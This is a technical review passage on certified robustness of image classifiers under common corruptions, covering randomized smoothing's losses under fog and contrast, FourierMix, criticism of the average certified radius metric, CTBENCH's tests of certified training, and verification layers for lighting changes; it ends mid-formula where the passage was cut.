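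Smoothing's certificates are as valid around foggy images as around clear ones, because the theorem holds for any image, whatever its source. However, the certificates around foggy images are smaller, and the certified label is wrong more often. Sun, Mehra and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that these losses make smoothing's guarantees "useless" under low-frequency corruption.

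### Fog and contrast account for most of the low-frequency loss

Results can differ widely within a group. For Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, the ACR is 0.439 under brightness changes, close to the 0.448 under Gaussian noise. Snow gives 0.394 and frost 0.347, but fog gives only 0.187 and contrast 0.137. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would average 0.393, above the middle group's average.

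ImageNet shows the same pattern more strongly. The ACR is higher under brightness changes (0.419) than under Gaussian noise (0.342), but it falls to 0.013 under fog and 0.027 under contrast, so foggy or low-contrast photographs have almost no certified radius on average. The other three low-frequency corruptions average 0.246, again slightly better than the middle group at 0.228.

A brightness change is about as low in frequency as a corruption can be, so frequency alone cannot explain these results. Geometry explains part of them. Multiplying the contrast by c < 1 pulls every pixel towards the image's mean, so two images with the same mean brightness and a distance D between them end up at distance cD. If a classifier gives the low-contrast images different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to at most cD. At c = 0.4, this limit is 60% lower than at full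 contrast, whatever the classifier. Fog also lowers contrast, because it adds a pale layer over the scene. A uniform brightness shift leaves the distance between two images unchanged, except where pixels clip at white.

Reduced contrast is a further difficulty for smoothing, because the noise it adds has a fixed size and the picture becomes weaker relative to that noise.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too hard, because networks trained for robustness without certificates keep high accuracy on them. That accuracy shows that the labels are still recoverable, but it is little evidence about certified radii, which must shrink on low-contrast images even for a classifier that labels every one correctly.

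### Adding one frequency at a time

To check that the result does not depend on one benchmark, Sun, Mehra and colleagues used a method from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The test adds a single wave to every image and repeats this for each frequency in turn:

1. Choose a frequency and build the wave pattern U for it, scaled to an L2 length of 1.
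2. Multiply U by 4 and by a random sign, and add it to a clean CIFAR-10 image, treating the three colour channels independently.
3. Compute the certified radius around the altered image, and average over 200 images.
4. Plot the average at the position of that frequency on a map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

All the waves have an ℓ2 norm of 4, so any differences on the map come from frequency and direction. That norm is more than four times the largest radius the procedure can certify at σ = 0.25, so none of the certificates around the clean images covers the altered ones.

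For all three training methods, the ACR was high near the edges of the map and always below 0.3 in the low-to-middle frequency range. The networks therefore have a weakness at lower frequencies that is not specific to fog or to how CIFAR-10-C simulates it. The test does not show how much of the fog result this weakness explains, because fog also lowers the contrast of the image, which adding a wave does not do.

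### The spectral explanation

Sun, Mehra and colleagues start their explanation from the statistics of photographs, in which power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. On a CIFAR-10 image, a wave that repeats 16 times across the picture has on average about 1/256 of the power of one that repeats once. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it has the same expected power at every frequency.

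Noise that is mild compared with the low frequencies of a photograph can overwhelm the high ones. A network trained on images with this noise gains little from fine detail, because the noise has usually destroyed it, so the network learns to rely on the broad structure that survives. It then tolerates corruptions that affect fine detail but is vulnerable to those that damage the broad structure.

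Yin and colleagues had already found this pattern in networks without smoothing or certificates. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1, then tested both on CIFAR-10-C. The figures are percent accuracies, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Normal training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 |
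| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |

These networks had no certificates, so both the gains and the losses come from training with noise. Yin and colleagues added no noise at test time, so test-time noise cannot have caused the losses on fog and contrast.

The same reasoning explains why smoothed networks do well on noise corruptions. Their certified radii are far too small to be the cause. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing noise has an L2 length of about 14, but an average certified radius of 0.461 covers only noise with a standard deviation up to about 0.008, or two steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

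The network does better on noisy test images because they resemble its training images. If a corruption adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and smoothing adds more with a standard deviation of 0.25, the combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.27. This is only 8% more noise than the network was trained on, so its votes hardly change. A good score on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C is evidence that the network generalises from one noise level to a slightly higher one.

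### Where frequency fails as a predictor

Yin and colleagues tested whether adding low-frequency noise to the training data would cure a network's low-frequency weakness, as it should if the weakness simply reflects what the network sees in training. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency of an image and built random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. Training on this "fog noise" made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as the theory predicts. But it made the network less accurate on actual fog at every severity, with accuracy under the heaviest fog falling from 74% to 46%.

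The suggested reason is that high frequencies carry little of the picture in a photograph, so a network can learn to ignore them without losing much, which is not true of low frequencies. Fog and fog noise also differ in ways that a spectrum of average strengths does not show. Real fog has a consistent structure and reduces contrast, while the waves in fog noise vary independently of each other.

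Other evidence suggests that contrast is a special case. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) tested 6,466 network designs that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Designs that better withstood attacks also tended to be more accurate on every CIFAR-10-C corruption at its highest severity, except contrast. Fog, which is also a low-frequency corruption, followed the general trend. Because the study compares designs with each other, it doesn't show what adversarial training does to any one of them, so it doesn't contradict the losses that Yin and colleagues measured. It does suggest that "low frequency" covers corruptions that affect networks in different ways.

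The spectral account is therefore a good description of how noise training changes a network, and it predicts the gains on noise and blur fairly well. It is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a particular low-frequency corruption such as fog, so finding out how a smoothed network performs on fog requires testing it on foggy images.

### FourierMix

Sun, Mehra and colleagues took the spectral explanation as the basis for a new way of altering training images, which they call FourierMix. The aim is to vary all frequencies in proportion to their natural strength, where white noise mostly affects the high ones. The method builds each altered image as follows:

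1. Take the Fourier transform of the training image, which gives an amplitude and a phase for every frequency.
2. Multiply each amplitude by a random factor between 1 − s and 1 + s, where s ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Strong and weak frequencies change by similar percentages.
3. Add a random shift to each phase. The phases carry most of what makes a picture recognisable, so the method limits the shifts, to between π/12 and π/4 on CIFAR-10 depending on the chosen severity.
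4. Transform back to an ordinary image, and blend it with a copy of the original that has undergone a random affine transformation, a class that includes rotation, shifting and shearing.
5. Repeat this several times, average the results with random weights, and blend the average with the original image.

The second component is a loss that penalises inconsistent predictions. For each training image, the method makes two FourierMix versions, then two noisy copies of the original and of each version. The first level of the loss penalises differences between the class probabilities predicted for the two noisy copies of each image. The second level averages the predictions for each pair of copies and penalises differences between the three averages. Sun, Mehra and colleagues call this hierarchical consistency regularisation and add it to the usual classification loss on noisy copies of the original.

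Consistency training improves smoothing on its own, because the certified radius depends on how often the model gives noisy copies of an image the same label. Comparing the full method only with plain Gaussian augmentation would therefore not show how much of the gain comes from FourierMix, so the table separates the effects of FourierMix and consistency training. "Single-level consistency" is an older, simpler version of the consistency loss.

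| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 low | ImageNet clean | ImageNet low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian noise, single-level consistency | 0.535 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix, no consistency loss | 0.455 | 0.326 | not reported | not reported |
| FourierMix, single-level consistency | 0.522 | 0.375 | 0.751 | 0.242 |
| FourierMix, hierarchical consistency | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.239 |

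On CIFAR-10, the full method raises low-frequency ACR by 0.083, from 0.301 to 0.384. Consistency training without FourierMix raises it by 0.045, and FourierMix without consistency training raises it by 0.025. Consistency training enlarges the radii on clean and corrupted images alike, so the relative drop in ACR under low-frequency corruption stays at 35%. FourierMix reduces that drop to 28%, with or without consistency training.

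On ImageNet, consistency training alone raises the low-frequency ACR from 0.155 to 0.220, and adding FourierMix raises it only to 0.242. AugMix, an older method that blends several simply altered copies of an image, reaches 0.238 with the same consistency loss. With 350 images for each corruption and severity, the difference between FourierMix and AugMix could easily be chance. Sun, Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchical loss gives no improvement on ImageNet. Fog remains essentially unsolved on this dataset, where the best method reaches an ACR of 0.041, compared with 0.013 for plain Gaussian augmentation.

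The FourierMix paper's figures do not support its claim that the method helps to "eliminate" the frequency bias of smoothed networks. The relative losses of 28% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet are still large. The paper's conclusion is more cautious and lists the gap between high and low frequencies as an open problem.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to CIFAR-10-C̄, a later collection of ten corruptions that look different from those in CIFAR-10-C. FourierMix with the hierarchical loss reaches a mean ACR of 0.419 on it, compared with 0.393 for Gaussian noise with consistency training and 0.314 for Gaussian noise alone. This is fairly convincing evidence that the gains carry over, since the collection was not designed around Fourier transforms. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, shows why the test matters. Without a consistency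 loss, it does slightly better than plain Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but worse on CIFAR-10-C̄ (0.304 against 0.314). They attribute this to overlap between AutoAugment's edits and the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

CIFAR-10-F, the benchmark introduced with FourierMix, is weaker evidence for the method. It consists of 192 test sets, each with random noise concentrated around a chosen frequency. FourierMix beats AugMix on it by 11.8% on average when both use the hierarchical loss. FourierMix and CIFAR-10-F use different formulas, but both alter amplitudes and phases, so some advantage is to be expected.

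Test-time adaptation, a remedy that takes less computation, adjusts some of a trained network's internal statistics using a sample of the corrupted images. With 500 images for each adjustment, two versions of it failed to help, slightly lowering the mean ACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357. The appendix also reports a low-frequency weakness in a smaller network trained with interval bounds.

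### What the average certified radius leaves out

Nearly all of these results use ACR, which falls both when the network misclassifies more images, since each of those counts as zero, and when the radii around correctly classified images shrink. A wrong label on a foggy image is a problem for every user, but a smaller radius around a correctly classified image matters only if something changes the image further.

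A repetition of the experiment makes it possible to separate the two. Jeong, Kim and Shin followed the design of the original preprint, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, and tested seven training methods on CIFAR-10-C at σ = 0.25. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, they list both ACR and the share of images that the smoothed network classifies correctly without abstaining. Dividing the first by the second gives the mean radius among correctly classified images. For Gaussian augmentation the results are:

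| Test images | Accuracy | ACR | Mean radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6% | 0.424 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.8% | 0.412 | 0.58 |
| Brightness | 71.0% | 0.378 | 0.53 |
| Frost | 65.6% | 0.298 | 0.45 |
| Fog | 52.4% | 0.197 | 0.38 |
| Contrast | 39.4% | 0.146 | 0.37 |
| All 15 corruptions | 64.4% | 0.343 | 0.53 |

The pattern that Sun, Mehra and colleagues found clearly holds up, and ACR is again far lower under fog and contrast than under any other corruption. Averaged over all corruptions, almost all of the fall in ACR comes from lost accuracy, since the mean radius hardly changes. Under fog, accuracy and mean radius each fall by about a third. Under contrast, the radius falls by a third and accuracy by almost half. The geometry of contrast would lead one to expect smaller radii, but the lost accuracy means that the networks also fail more often at the basic task of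 classification. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only 100 images for each combination of corruption and severity.

Using ACR alone can also lead to a poor choice of network. On foggy images, SmoothAdv has an ACR of 0.279, 42% higher than the 0.197 of Gaussian augmentation, but it classifies only 45.4% of the images correctly, against 52.4% for Gaussian augmentation. On low-contrast images, SmoothAdv's ACR is 56% higher and its accuracy almost five points lower. The network trained with Gaussian augmentation would probably be better for a driver-assistance camera in fog, despite its lower ACR.

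The main published criticism of average certified radius (ACR) comes from a separate research group. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Their example returns the same class for every image, so its votes are always unanimous, and the certified radius for a unanimous vote grows without limit as the number of noise samples increases. Images of other classes count as zero, but with enough samples the rest can raise the average to any value.

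The number of samples also affects which classifier has the higher ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues consider two equally common classes and σ = 1. They compare the constant classifier, which is wrong on half of the images, with a sensible one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly and so classifies every image correctly. With 50 samples, the constant classifier leads by 0.565 to 0.544. With 100, the sensible one leads by 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant one leads again, by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for any larger number.

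The cause is the shape of the radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image lengthens its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. This adds as much to the average radius as raising pA from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. Improvements that leave pA below one half add nothing.

Sun, Mao and colleagues found that training methods with high ACR neglect hard images. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation has an accuracy of 68.7% and an ACR of 0.562, while CAT-RS, the method of Jeong, Kim and Shin, has an accuracy of 62.3% and an ACR of 0.757. To show how easy it is to raise ACR, Sun, Mao and colleagues modified Gaussian augmentation to discard hard training images and concentrate on easy ones. The modified method had an ACR of 0.760, the highest of any method they tested on CIFAR-10, but an accuracy of only 59.3%.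 They recommend abandoning ACR and reporting either the distribution of pA over the test set or certified accuracy at each radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues tested only clean images, but the problem with ACR is likely to be worse for corrupted ones. Corruption makes many images hard, with a low pA, and changes in the results for those images barely affect ACR. A new training method could raise ACR on foggy images just by enlarging the radii of the few that were already easy. Sun, Mao and colleagues accept, however, that the newer methods certify more images at large radii, which is progress for anyone who needs them.

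The main findings on corruption do not depend on ACR, which rewards very large radii. The low-frequency weakness and a moderate benefit from FourierMix also appear in the robust accuracy that Sun, Mehra and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at a fixed L2 radius of 0.25. Gaussian augmentation gives 65.4% on clean images, 61.9% under high-frequency corruptions, 53.7% under middle-frequency ones and 44.6% under low-frequency ones. FourierMix gives 69.2% on clean images and 52.2% under low-frequency corruptions.

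### Larger pretrained networks

The networks in these tests are small by current standards and trained only on the dataset they were tested on. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports results for a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of captioned images (the CLIP method) and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 92.7% on clean images and 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C. In another version, which uses a diffusion model to remove the smoothing noise before classification, accuracy was 92.8% and 88.8%. Corruption lowered accuracy by about four points in both versions, compared with 12 for the smaller network that Jeong, Kim and Shin tested.

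The comparison somewhat favors the transformer because, whenever the smoothed classifier abstained, the evaluation used the unsmoothed classifier's answer, which has no certificate. Even so, it seems that the weakness of small networks explains much of the accuracy lost to corruption and that better pretraining can recover it.

Pretraining improved the certificates much less. The transformer with Gaussian augmentation had a clean ACR of 0.479. The network that Sun, Mehra and colleagues used was much less accurate but had nearly the same ACR, 0.461. This is partly because certification used 10,000 samples, which limits each radius to 0.80. The results don't include certified radii around corrupted images or separate accuracies for fog and contrast, the two corruptions on which smoothed networks had done worst.

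## Networks trained for L-infinity certificates, tested on corrupted images

Certified training for the L-infinity ball doesn't use random noise, so the corruption results for smoothed networks may not apply to it. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tested networks trained this way on corrupted images. Under most corruptions, the certified networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy than a standard network did, but brightness was a clear exception. On CIFAR-10 that share is misleading, because certified networks start from a much lower clean accuracy.

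### The corruption tests in CTBENCH

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in nine ways. Besides standard training, they used two adversarial methods, PGD (projected gradient descent) training and its later refinement EDAC. The six certified methods were IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. CROWN-IBP tightens the interval bounds with linear bounds. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

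The certified radii were 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues then tested the networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. None of the networks had been trained on the corruptions in these datasets. They plot the results for each corruption in a figure but don't include a table of accuracies.

On MNIST-C, they report that certified training improves on standard training for every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training fails too. Certified networks do better than adversarially trained ones on "canny edges", which replaces a digit with its outline, and worse on "stripe", which inverts the pixels in a vertical band through the centre. But they also say that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens the results, depending on the corruption, which is hard to reconcile with brightness being the only exception.

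They draw two further conclusions, both on fairly weak evidence. One is that the radius makes little difference for most corruptions. However, the MNIST networks certified at 0.1 were trained at 0.2, so the experiment actually compares training at 0.2 with training at 0.3.

A method's rank in certified accuracy also does not predict its rank on corrupted images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the six certified methods have certified accuracies between 93.64% and 93.95%, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.21 points. Their order therefore depends so much on chance that it could hardly predict their order on corrupted images. CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 allows a better test because certified accuracy there ranges from 55.99% to 64.41%, and Mao and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10-C results as consistent with those on MNIST-C.

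*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives another reason to distrust such rankings. It reports that differences in certified robustness between random seeds are larger than the gains from many published methods. The correlation between a seed's performance on one test set and its performance on a second was strong on MNIST but weak on a task of identifying frost on Mars.

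CTBENCH also chose each method's settings to maximise certified accuracy, and other settings might suit corrupted images better. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, show how much this choice can matter for a different goal, resistance to attacks. They tuned Exp-IBP, a method related to MTL-IBP that also blends an attack loss with an IBP loss, for this goal instead of for certified accuracy. In some experiments it matched or beat adversarial training with a five-step attack, although certified training is usually considered worse at resisting attacks.

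### A ratio that favours inaccurate networks

Mao and colleagues define generalisation to corrupted images as accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. On MNIST, dividing by clean accuracy barely changes the comparison, because every network they trained has a clean accuracy between about 98.5% and 99.6%.

On CIFAR-10, standard training reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, while the certified networks reach between 67% and 79% at radius 2/255 and between 48% and 54% at 8/255. As an illustration with invented corruption results, suppose that a corruption lowers the standard network's accuracy to 73.0% and the best 8/255 network's accuracy from 54.28% to 48.9%. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is then 0.80 for the standard network and 0.90 for the certified one. The certified network generalises better by this measure, but it misclassifies about half of the corrupted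 images, while the standard network misclassifies about a quarter.

Unless a corruption makes images easier to classify, the certified network cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 54.28% on corrupted images. The standard network would have to lose more than 40% of its clean accuracy before the certified one could overtake it. A useless classifier can have a perfect ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. One that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so its ratio is 1.

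The distortion also occurs in real data. Yin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and the normally trained one on 15 corruptions, and published the accuracies for each. The ratios below are calculated from those accuracies.

| Images | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Standard ratio | Adversarial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
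| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The adversarially trained network is more accurate than the standard one on eight of the 15 corruptions and less accurate on seven. It has the better ratio on every corruption except fog. The gap in clean accuracy between these two networks was only nine points, compared with 37 or more for the networks certified at 8/255.

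Mean corruption error scores a network's errors relative to those of a baseline network. With the standard network as the baseline at 100, the adversarially trained network scores 108. This is slightly worse, despite its higher average accuracy, because the standard network makes very few errors on some corruptions. On brightness, the standard network's error rate is 5.1%, so the adversarially trained network's 13.0% counts as two and a half times the baseline.

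The ratio is a reasonable measure of how much of a network's accuracy survives corruption, but someone choosing a network for a camera needs the accuracy itself. The networks certified at 8/255 are unlikely to offer an advantage in accuracy, since Yin and colleagues' larger standard network averaged at least 54% on every corruption. At 2/255, where clean accuracy reaches 78.82%, certified training could bring a meaningful gain on noise and some kinds of blur. Without the absolute accuracies, the claim that certified networks generalise better on CIFAR-10-C is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a network.

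### Why robust digit classifiers fail on brightness

The MNIST-C results do not have this problem. The failure on brightness is striking because a certificate at radius 0.3 covers even large shifts in pixel values. If a network with a certified accuracy of 94% at that radius scores below 94% on the brightened digits, the corruption must change some pixel values by more than 0.3.

Mu and Gilmer had seen the same failure in adversarially trained networks. A simple standard network classified 97% of brightened digits correctly, while two networks trained against PGD attacks classified only 45% and 10% correctly. Over all 15 corruptions, the standard network averaged 91% and the PGD-trained ones 80% and 79%.

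They cite an explanation from earlier work. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a network can withstand L-infinity changes by rounding each pixel to black or white at a threshold of about 0.5. A background pixel at 0 can then rise by 0.3 without affecting the answer. But if brightening lifts the whole background past the threshold, every pixel counts as white and the digit disappears. Rounding also doesn't help against impulse noise, which turns individual pixels fully black or white. On that corruption, the PGD-trained networks fell to 57% and 56%, while the standard network scored 95%. The certified networks in CTBENCH may also have learned to round pixels, but Mao and colleagues did not check.

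*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares the accuracy of a certified network, built by Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter in 2018, with that of a standard network of the same architecture. It does the same for a PGD-trained network. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Standard, design A | PGD-trained, design A | Standard, design B | Certified, design B |
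|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Brightness | 88 | 27 | 34 | 11 |
| Stripe | 88 | 40 | 41 | 20 |
| Impulse noise | 96 | 55 | 91 | 65 |
| Zigzag | 86 | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Scaling | 95 | 88 | 80 | 87 |
| Fog | 50 | 63 | 23 | 25 |
| Canny edges | 72 | 84 | 63 | 68 |
| All 15 corruptions | 86.9 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 68.6 |

As in CTBENCH, the certified network does little better than guessing on brightened digits and has an advantage on canny edges. The overall results differ from CTBENCH's, though, because the certified network beats its standard counterpart on only four corruptions (motion blur, scaling, fog and canny edges), roughly ties on two and loses on nine. Certified training has changed a lot since 2018, and the networks differ, so CTBENCH's result is more relevant to current methods. Still, the older result is a reason not to treat the benefit on MNIST-C as a general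 property of certified training.

The choice of baseline may matter as much as the training method. The two standard networks in the table differ by 12.6 points on average, more than twice the gap between the certified network and its counterpart. On fog, the PGD-trained network scored 65% in Mu and Gilmer's study and 63% in Rusak and colleagues' study, while the standard networks scored 92% and 50%, respectively. Adversarial training therefore looks harmful on fog in the first study and helpful in the second, almost entirely because the baselines differ.

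### How far the low-frequency results conflict

Sun, Mehra and colleagues report that smoothed networks are weak against low-frequency corruptions and, in an appendix, that networks given interval-based certified training also have this weakness. They trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, using the smaller ResNet-18 because the bounds on the deep network from their main experiments were too loose to certify anything. The table gives the robust accuracy they report at a radius of 0.25, in percent. This appears to be the share of images classified correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.25.

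| Method | Clean | High frequency | Middle | Low | Low as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 64% |
| Smoothing, Gaussian training | 65.0 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 42.8 | 66% |
| Smoothing, FourierMix | 67.8 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 46.2 | 68% |

Under low-frequency corruption, the CROWN-IBP network loses about the same share of its score as the network smoothed with plain Gaussian training. Its much lower overall scores are less informative, because interval methods are poorly suited to the L2 norm. Mao and colleagues restrict their own benchmark to L-infinity because, they explain, the shape of an L2 ball is hard to track through the layers of a network.

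At first sight this contradicts the claim in CTBENCH that certified training helps with corrupted images. But the two studies measure different things:

- Sun, Mehra and colleagues compare kinds of corruption within one network. Mao and colleagues compare a certified network with a standard one on the same corruption. The appendix has no standard baseline, and it could hardly have a useful one, since verifiers can certify almost nothing for standard networks.
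- The appendix counts certificates around corrupted images, while CTBENCH counts correct answers. Low contrast limits the certificates even where every label is right.
- The main results in CTBENCH are on MNIST-C, which includes brightness and fog but not contrast, frost or snow.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on some corruptions and reduce it on others. In Yin and colleagues' figures, the adversarially trained network averages 81% on the five high-frequency corruptions, compared with 69% for the standard network. On the four low-frequency ones, it averages 80%, compared with 88%. It does better than the standard network on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and clearly worse on fog.

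The two studies partly agree on CIFAR-10-C. In their appendix, Mao and colleagues write that adversarial and certified training help against blur, noise and pixelation, but leave networks less resilient than standard training does to global changes such as brightness and contrast, which are both in the low-frequency group. The studies may still disagree on fog, frost and snow, which Mao and colleagues do not single out. We cannot tell from the appendix on CROWN-IBP, because it gives only group averages. Such averages can mislead, since smoothed networks did well on brightness but badly on fog and contrast.

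Mao and colleagues explain the pattern by distance, arguing that robust training protects the immediate neighbourhood of an image and that global changes fall outside it. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because noise also falls outside that neighbourhood. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 3/255 changes about 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by more than 8/255, which puts the image outside the largest certified ball.

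The frequency of the change is more likely what separates noise from brightness. Yin and colleagues added random noise to test images, keeping its L2 length fixed and confining it to a narrow band of frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one in the lowest band, but the adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies. Certified training probably has a similar effect, since it also makes a network insensitive to small independent changes in the pixels, but Mao and colleagues did not run this kind of frequency test.

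The results suggest that certified training constrains a network more strongly than adversarial training does, often more than is needed to handle corruptions that no attacker chose. This would fit the low accuracy of certified networks on clean images, since they lose performance to withstand worst cases that fog or blur would never produce.

### Transfer from adversarial training and random noise

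Networks trained without certificates have been tested on these benchmarks for longer, and the results depend heavily on the dataset. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy under corruption by almost four points on CIFAR-10, while Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by ten points on ImageNet-C. These are their figures, in percent, for two adversarially trained networks and their standard counterparts.

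| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Even the advantage on noise is gone here, and the losses on fog and contrast are far larger than on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-152 also has an extra layer that removes noise from its internal features, so its figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. These mixed results help explain how Gilmer and colleagues could doubt that robustness in the norm ball carries over to other changes, while Mangal and colleagues could cite experiments in which it did. They also limit what can be concluded about full-size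 photographs from CTBENCH's corruption results, which cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the largest dataset in the benchmark, TinyImageNet, consists of small pictures.

Training on random noise from a norm ball is even simpler, because it requires no search for a worst case. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained three network designs on such noise and tested them on 19 realistic corruptions. They also computed the error without the four noise corruptions, to see whether the training helped with other kinds of corruption. The table gives the change in error relative to standard training, in percentage points and averaged over the designs. Negative numbers are improvements. The CIFAR columns average the results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

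| Training noise | CIFAR, all 19 | CIFAR, without noise types | TinyImageNet, all 19 | TinyImageNet, without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | −2.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| L2 | −3.7 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Mixture of L0, L2 and L-infinity | −13.0 | −4.8 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

L0 noise sets a random share of the pixel values to 0 or 1. Training on noise from the L-infinity ball alone barely helps outside the noise corruptions on CIFAR, and it hurts on TinyImageNet. The mixture works better, although on TinyImageNet it helps by less than one point outside the noise corruptions.

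Siedel and colleagues note that brightening is an L-infinity change that alters every pixel equally. Random sampling almost never produces it. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, the changes largely cancel out, and the average over the image typically moves by only about 1% of ε. A network can therefore be given many samples from the ball, none of which noticeably changes the overall brightness. A certificate for the same ball does cover uniform shifts of up to ε, which is an advantage of certification over sampling.

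Siedel and colleagues also cite *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) for the finding that networks trained on a single type of noise overfit to its type and strength. This is consistent with the mixture's advantage over each norm by itself.

Some of the newest work on robust training still measures certificates and corruptions separately. Melis and colleagues built their 2026 method on the CTBENCH code and evaluate it by clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under a standard set of attacks. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests on CIFAR-10-C and reports higher accuracy than competing methods at every severity, but it compares adversarially trained networks only with each other.

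Ordinary data augmentation has a better record on corrupted images than noise from a norm ball. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, AugMix, an augmentation method that provides no certificate, cut one network design's average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 25.4% to 13.1% and slightly lowered its error on clean images.

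## Uneven lighting and MRI bias fields: a transformation layer before the network

A verifier can prove that a classifier is robust to a large change of lighting if it searches over the settings of the light instead of over the pixels. Neither AugMix nor certified training for a ball of pixels provides such a proof. Researchers put a transformation layer in front of the classifier. This layer takes the lighting settings as input and outputs the altered image. Together, the layer and the classifier form an ordinary network with very few inputs, so existing verifiers can handle it. Networks trained this way have certificates for changes of overall brightness well beyond the usual certified balls on CIFAR-10. Their certificates for uneven lighting are much weaker than the published radii suggest.

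### Layers that produce the altered image

Kouvaros and Lomuscio used such layers in 2018 to verify networks against changes of lighting and geometry. Mohapatra and colleagues (2020), in *Towards verifying robustness of neural networks against a family of semantic perturbations*, developed the idea into Semantify-NN, a general method for changes that are large in the usual norms but simple to describe, such as a shift of colour. The method inserts a layer before any classifier, so that a verifier built for norm balls can check the combined network.

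DeepCert, a verification tool from 2021, treats haze in a similar way. It mixes every pixel with a fixed fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tC = x + t(C − x),

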